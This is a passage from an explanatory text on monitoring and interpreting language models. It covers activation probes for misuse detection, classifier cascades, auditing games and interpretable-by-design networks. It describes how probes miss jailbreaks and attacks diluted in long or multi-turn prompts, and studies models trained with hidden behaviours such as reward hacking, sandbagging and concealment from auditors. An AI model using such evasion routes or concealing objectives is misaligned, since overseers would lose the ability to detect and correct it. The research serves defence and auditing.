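The shop's checkout alert has the same parts: a quantity, a threshold and an action. But the shop measures time directly, whereas the probe's score is a guess about harm, learned from examples. It may therefore go wrong on requests unlike the examples. Kramár and colleagues tested this by changing the inputs in several ways, and compared their probes with a prompt that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify each request:

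| Mistake | Simple probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags ordinary long requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
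| Misses known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses newly written jailbreaks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

(A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request to get it past a model's safeguards.)

The simple probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages scores across all the tokens. A harmful request of 20 tokens that score 4 each averages 4 on its own and sets off the alert. If a user pastes it next to 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average drops to about −1 and the alert does not go off.

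Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average solves this but creates the opposite problem, because among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will probably score high by chance. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long requests. As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

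A probe needs very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues put it at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model needs. On their weighted measure of all mistakes, where lower is better, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. They write that a variant of the probe beats every language model tested, but in their results that variant scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

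The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Long prompts look like a solvable problem, but deliberate evasion doesn't yet. The selected probe missed over 40% of the newly written jailbreaks, and the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. People who want to misuse a model will look for wording that keeps the probe's score low, whereas nobody has a reason to hide a slow checkout from monitoring.

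### One harmful request in ten thousand

A false-alarm rate of about 1% sounds low, but it has awkward consequences when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it flags 9,999 of those. The share of alarms that are real is

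$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

A company that refused every flagged request would turn away about 105 innocent users for each harmful request it stopped. If it sent those requests to human reviewers instead, about one in a hundred would be harmful.

The shop's alert avoids this problem because it combines data from thousands of checkouts. One slow checkout proves little, but when at least 5% of checkouts take more than two seconds, something has probably changed. An alert about misuse, however, has to evaluate each request separately.

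A more careful check of the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reads all 10,094 requests, again detecting 95% of the harmful ones and flagging 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The company misses five more harmful requests, but runs this expensive check on only about 1% of its traffic.

That calculation assumes that the language model finds the probe's false alarms as easy to dismiss as any other harmless request. They are probably harder, because something about them already resembled an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14% of harmless security questions. At a rate of 14%, the check would let through 1,400 false alarms:

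| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then a check with unrelated mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Probe, then a check that flags 14% of the false alarms | 90 | 1,400 | 6% |

The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the probe and the check make different mistakes, and Anthropic's researchers have some evidence that they do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less between a probe and a separate language-model classifier than between two such classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers.

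Their full system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations during the whole exchange, including the model's answer as it appears. It uses a running average of its scores, so that one odd token doesn't set it off. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

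$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The team tried the system in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a software engineering practice in which a new version processes live traffic without its decisions taking effect. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier one that ran a classifier on everything.

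The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the 500 refused requests were harmful. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example, there would be only 100 harmful requests, so at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. The team's two previous systems cost much more to run but refused slightly less traffic, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the low rate isn't entirely due to the new design.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. These attackers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system tested. At the oldest system's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if the attempts were independent. The improvement is plausible, but the count is too small to establish it.

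Google's researchers tested a similar arrangement, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reading 8% of requests, the pair made fewer weighted mistakes than either did alone, though the margins of error overlapped. This is fairly good evidence that probes are useful in practice for catching already defined types of misuse, mainly because they reduce how many requests the language model, which takes more compute, has to read.

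### What counts as normal

None of these probes would have flagged the agent that answered 491. An engineer could train one to detect answers that contradict a tool's output, but only after somebody had noticed the behaviour and collected examples. In Majors's terms, a probe is a monitoring tool, because it tracks something people named in advance. Each new question requires new labelled examples and another round of training.

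Searching through features is closer to observability because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Once they have trained a sparse autoencoder, they can check which of its latents were unusually active in a puzzling conversation, though they can find only what the autoencoder has a latent for. Anthropic used autoencoder features and attribution graphs this way when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release, along with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, has a section on what Anthropic calls large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from training.

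Even a thorough search requires some idea of what is abnormal. A web service usually has a stated target, such as finishing 99% of checkouts within two seconds, so anyone can see when it misses. But nobody has specified what a language model's activations should be during a normal conversation.

Engineers can instead learn what is usual from past data. TRUFFLD, one of the systems in Sisodia's survey, models the normal behaviour of each step in serving a language model and flags departures from it. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter model, it found faulty steps almost perfectly. This approach works for timings partly because a step that takes far longer than usual is nearly always undesirable, but unusual activations may only mean that a user has asked about an uncommon topic in a less common language.

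The number of features makes this worse. Suppose an autoencoder has 100,000 latents, and an engineer sets an alert on each one at a level it exceeds on only one token in 10,000. On average,

$$100{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=10$$

latents will pass their limits at every token, or 10,000 in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, even if nothing is wrong. She could raise the limits or group related alerts, but she would still have to decide which ones matter.

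This difficulty also affects transcripts, though less severely. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2026), Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says that people find it hard to agree on a definition of sycophancy, and that many behaviours have no standard for what counts as good. Still, a person who reads the exchange about 492 and 491 can recognise that the model should have mentioned the difference, while few people could judge this from a list of activations.

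### Auditing with and without internal access

Internal access is worth the effort if it reveals problems that reading a model's outputs would miss. Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the process that rewarded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool contributed, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In a separate game, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

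Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built many more models to audit. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two methods, one stricter than the other, to train the models not to confess. This gave $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

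The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a separate language model judged that at least one described the hidden behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results, without needing access to the audited model's internals. One of these tools had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the audited model write the user's side of the conversation and raised it to 53.2%.

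The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models trained on conversations and the same milder method, they changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering the models towards honesty lowered overall success the most, to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

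Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. One model was subtly biased against AI regulation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about specific laws. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with two of the prompt-writing tools, which had no internal access.

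The auditor also failed to use good evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, yet the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Engineers have a similar problem when they are given a dashboard and don't know which chart to look at. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

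The comparison also tested the internal tools narrowly. The autoencoder and the activation oracle examined activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the hidden behaviour, while the auditor could give the prompt-writing tools hints about what to try next. The results therefore show how well these particular tools worked, but a researcher who read activations from well-chosen prompts might learn more.

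Two other benchmarks help explain when outputs are enough. *Pando* (2026) varies whether a model's explanations of its decisions are accurate, misleading or missing. When the explanations were accurate, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution could help, but most internal methods still didn't. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with planted biases about race, gender and age. Auditors who used only outputs succeeded more often with models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). Similarly, software engineers rarely need a debugger when the log records why a program failed.

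An Anthropic test of natural language autoencoders also suggests that access to a model's internals helps when its outputs reveal little. Auditing agents had to find out why a model had become misaligned without seeing its training data. According to The Decoder, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the cause in 12% of runs, while those limited to conversation or to sparse autoencoders almost never did. That success rate is too low for an engineer to rely on, but the tool did recover information that the others missed.

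All of these results come from behaviours that researchers deliberately put into the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that such results can vary a lot with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The Decoder reports one natural case in which reading activations led researchers to the cause of a behaviour. For one English prompt, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the model's training data contained English prompts paired with replies in other languages, and later confirmed this.

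## Training networks whose parts have assigned meanings

The auditors in AuditBench had to inspect models that nobody had designed for inspection. Software engineers try to avoid this problem by choosing names and adding logging while they write a program. Some researchers have tried to do something similar when training networks, either by assigning meanings to some of a network's units in advance or by restricting its connections enough that people can follow them. Assigning meanings most directly addresses the objection that a network's parts have no designed semantics.

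### From X-ray to bone spur to grade

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named properties and then bases its answer on that list alone. The idea is old, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to convert an ordinary modern network into such a model.

Their main example grades osteoarthritis of the knee, which radiologists do by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The data held 36,369 examples, in which radiologists had recorded ten of these signs along with the grade. The first part of the network, $g$, turns an X-ray $x$ into ten numbers $\hat c$, one for each sign. The second part, $f$, never receives the X-ray and calculates the grade $\hat y$ from the ten numbers:

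$$x\;\longrightarrow\;\hat c=g(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\hat y=f(\hat c)$$

To build this, the researchers resized one layer of an image network to ten units and added a second term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=(\hat y-y)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{10}(\hat c_j-c_j)^2$$

Here $y$ is the radiologists' grade, $c_j$ is their reading of sign $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the signs in the loss. If the radiologists scored the bone spurs 2 and the network's unit for spurs outputs 0.5, the loss rises by $2.25\lambda$ even when the final grade is right. The unit's name is therefore a specification of its output, and training penalises departures from it.

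Naming parts of the network did not reduce accuracy on this task. On a scale from 0 to 3, the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the same network without concept labels. A bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. Building the names in also worked better in this case than looking for them afterwards. When Koh and colleagues used probes to read the ten signs from the ordinary network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

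On a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. But when the researchers gave each species one kind of background in training and a different one in the test, the bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong and the ordinary network 62.7%. The bottleneck model probably did better because many species share an attribute like black wings, so the attribute isn't tied to a single background.

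A bottleneck model also lets a user correct a concept while the model is in use. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can overwrite the model's value for that sign, and $f$ recalculates the grade. This is very close to changing a variable at a breakpoint, and the person making the change knows what the variable should hold. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's readings with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, which Lee and colleagues cite as a successful repair. No radiologists took part in the simulation, and Koh and colleagues say that only careful human studies could show whether a doctor and the model together do better than either alone.

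### One field, two pieces of information

In one version of the knee model, replacing the predicted signs with their true values made the grades slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so errors in the signs hardly affected the loss. The values of the ten units came to differ from the signs they were meant to represent, and $f$ learned to grade from those values rather than the true ones.

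A subtler fault, known as concept leakage, can occur even when the units look accurate. Suppose an X-ray shows bone spurs that radiologists would score 2, along with other evidence of arthritis that isn't on the list. The network has no unit for that evidence, but $g$ can output 2.2 for the spurs, and $f$ can learn to treat the extra 0.2 as a reason for a higher grade. With $\lambda=1$, the inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the loss. If it also reduces the error in the grade from 0.5 to 0.3, the grade's part of the loss falls by $0.25-0.09=0.16$, so training will favour it. A radiologist who later corrects 2.2 to 2 unknowingly deletes the information about the other evidence.

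Programmers misuse variables in the same way. If the shop's software has no field for express delivery, somebody in a hurry might mark express orders by writing "GB-X" in `delivery_country`. The compiler accepts this because it checks only that the field contains text. The program that prints the courier labels checks for the X, so express orders are handled correctly until a colleague notices the odd country code and changes it to "GB". One person in the shop knew about the trick, and a code review could have caught it. Nobody chose the network's encoding, and it would pass a test of the concept's accuracy because 2.2 is acceptably close to 2.

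One defence is to train the two parts separately, so that $f$ learns only from the radiologists' readings and cannot learn a private code. When Koh and colleagues also tried this, the typical error was a little higher without corrections, at 0.435, but this version was the most accurate once all ten signs had been corrected. Another option is to give the network a direct route from the X-ray to the grade for whatever the list leaves out. But that route may also carry information about bone spurs, and then overwriting the spur unit no longer removes their influence.

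### Sparse wiring without names

Nobody has a list of the concepts needed to continue any piece of text, as radiologists had for the signs of arthritis. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI in November 2025, describes an approach that needs no such list. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron in these models takes input from only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer takes input from all of them.

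The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Their algorithm can switch off any node, meaning a neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes, by fixing it at its average activation. It searches for the smallest set of nodes that still achieves a chosen target loss on the task. The circuit consists of these nodes and the weights between them.

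These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later in the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. That signal determines which mark the model writes. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks dropped severely.

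The researchers' best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting the opening brackets, and compares the average with a threshold. In a 10-token text, for example, a plain list with one opening bracket would average 0.1 and a nested list with two would average 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But a 40-token nested list would average only 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as plain. The real model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused errors by putting stray brackets in a comment. Engineers can find bugs this way by reading code, but people rarely manage it with a trained network.

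Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. However, making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability. The team has also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

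Sparsity simplifies a network's wiring but doesn't assign meanings to its parts. Gao and colleagues named channel 985 the "quote detector" after studying its circuit, and each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day. Some nodes kept the same meaning on ordinary Python code and others didn't. In the harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A sparse network therefore resembles a tidily written program without its symbol table, which is a great improvement on one giant function, but an engineer still has to work out what each part is for.

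### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 labels

Guide Labs has made the most ambitious attempt to put named concepts into a language model. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that any token the model generates can be traced to the input, to concepts people understand and to the model's training data. The technical report that followed in June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, defines a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a description for people to read. This pair is essentially an entry in a symbol table, and here somebody writes the description before training begins.

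Another language model assigns most of the meanings. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags by similarity, discarded the incoherent groups and had a language model name the rest. It added fixed lists of labels for tone, demographic references and safety topics, bringing the total to 33,732. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

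Guide Labs checked the names by showing people the words most typical of a concept and asking them to rate possible names out of 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50, though this part of the study covered only 34 concepts. The labels on the passages are less reliable than the names, and much less reliable as a specification than the radiologists' readings. A language model rated the labels' relevance to text that the labelling model hadn't trained on, and the average was 2.94 out of 5.

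Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens. Its concept layer comes after the transformer's last layer and splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{named}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unnamed}}+\varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is the direction for a named concept, and $k_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for the current token. The second sum covers the unnamed concepts, which are three times as numerous, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score of each possible token is a linear function of $h$, so it divides into the same parts. The word "dividend" might get 2.7 from named concepts (including 2.1 from "investing"), 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder, for a total of 4.6. Deleting the "investing" concept would lower the score to exactly 2.5.

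Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up exactly to $h$ for any list of directions, even one with meaningless names. Whether the names are accurate depends on the training. One term in the loss compares the concept weights with each passage's labels, and training randomly removes part of $\varepsilon$ so that the model can't rely on it. To discourage leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concept weights with the labels, but phased this out in the last stage of training.

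Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the model's scores. That measure combines the named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributes. In the "dividend" example it would be 91%, and would stay 91% if the named concepts contributed 0.2 and the unnamed ones 4.0. After training, people have to work out what the unnamed concepts mean, as they do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some identified this way, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

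A fixed list has one clear advantage over autoencoders, which is that two training runs would use the same 33,732 names. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders often differed in which latents they used. The same name could still mean slightly different things in different runs.

### Testing the names

All the figures for Steerling-8B come from its maker, Guide Labs. Near the end of the main training run, the company tried steering the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model grade the results. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than asking for them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the writing was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, mostly uncommon ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered. A programmer would be surprised if changes to a third of a program's variables had no effect.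 Guide Labs concluded that the model had never been trained with such edits, and added them to the last stage of training.

In a forum post, *Steerling-8B*, an outside commenter raised the more basic objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The commenter didn't test this, and the design partly answers it, since removing a concept's contribution does change the scores. But the transformer calculates the concept weights, and the layer doesn't show how. The model could compute an answer from something outside the listed concepts and then activate whichever concepts lead to that answer.

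Outsiders can run the model and check whether editing a concept has the effect the concept's name suggests. The claims about training are harder to check because the release doesn't include the training code, as Guide Labs notes in the software's documentation.

### What the constraints cost

| | Concept bottleneck | Weight-sparse transformer | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the meaning | Experts and other human labellers | Researchers, after training | Mostly language models, before training |
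| What enforces it | A loss on the labels, and an answer that uses only the concepts | Nothing (the zeros limit only the connections) | A loss on the labels, and random loss of the remainder |
| Cost in performance | None for X-rays; 19.9% errors against 17.5% for birds | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | About 10% below similar models that used 2 to 16 times the computation |
| Largest model tried | Inception-v3, an image network | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 8 billion parameters |

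The 10% figure for Steerling-8B doesn't isolate the effect of its concept layer, because the models it was compared with also had far more training. Guide Labs' series of smaller models trained with and without the layer is better evidence. The company concludes from these that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. Its results for small models also predicted the large model's loss fairly well (2.61 predicted, 2.72 actual).

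The overhead is low partly because the constraint applies to only a small part of the model. The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the rest is a transformer whose neurons and attention heads have no assigned meanings. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable. Gao and colleagues constrained every matrix in their models, which required at least a hundred times the computation.

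A model with a layer like Steerling-8B's is comparable to a program that keeps a good log of its last step. If Llama had had such a layer when it compared 9.8 with 9.11, the log might have shown a concept for dates or Bible verses raising the score of the wrong answer. The comparison itself would have happened in earlier layers, whose parts have no assigned meanings.
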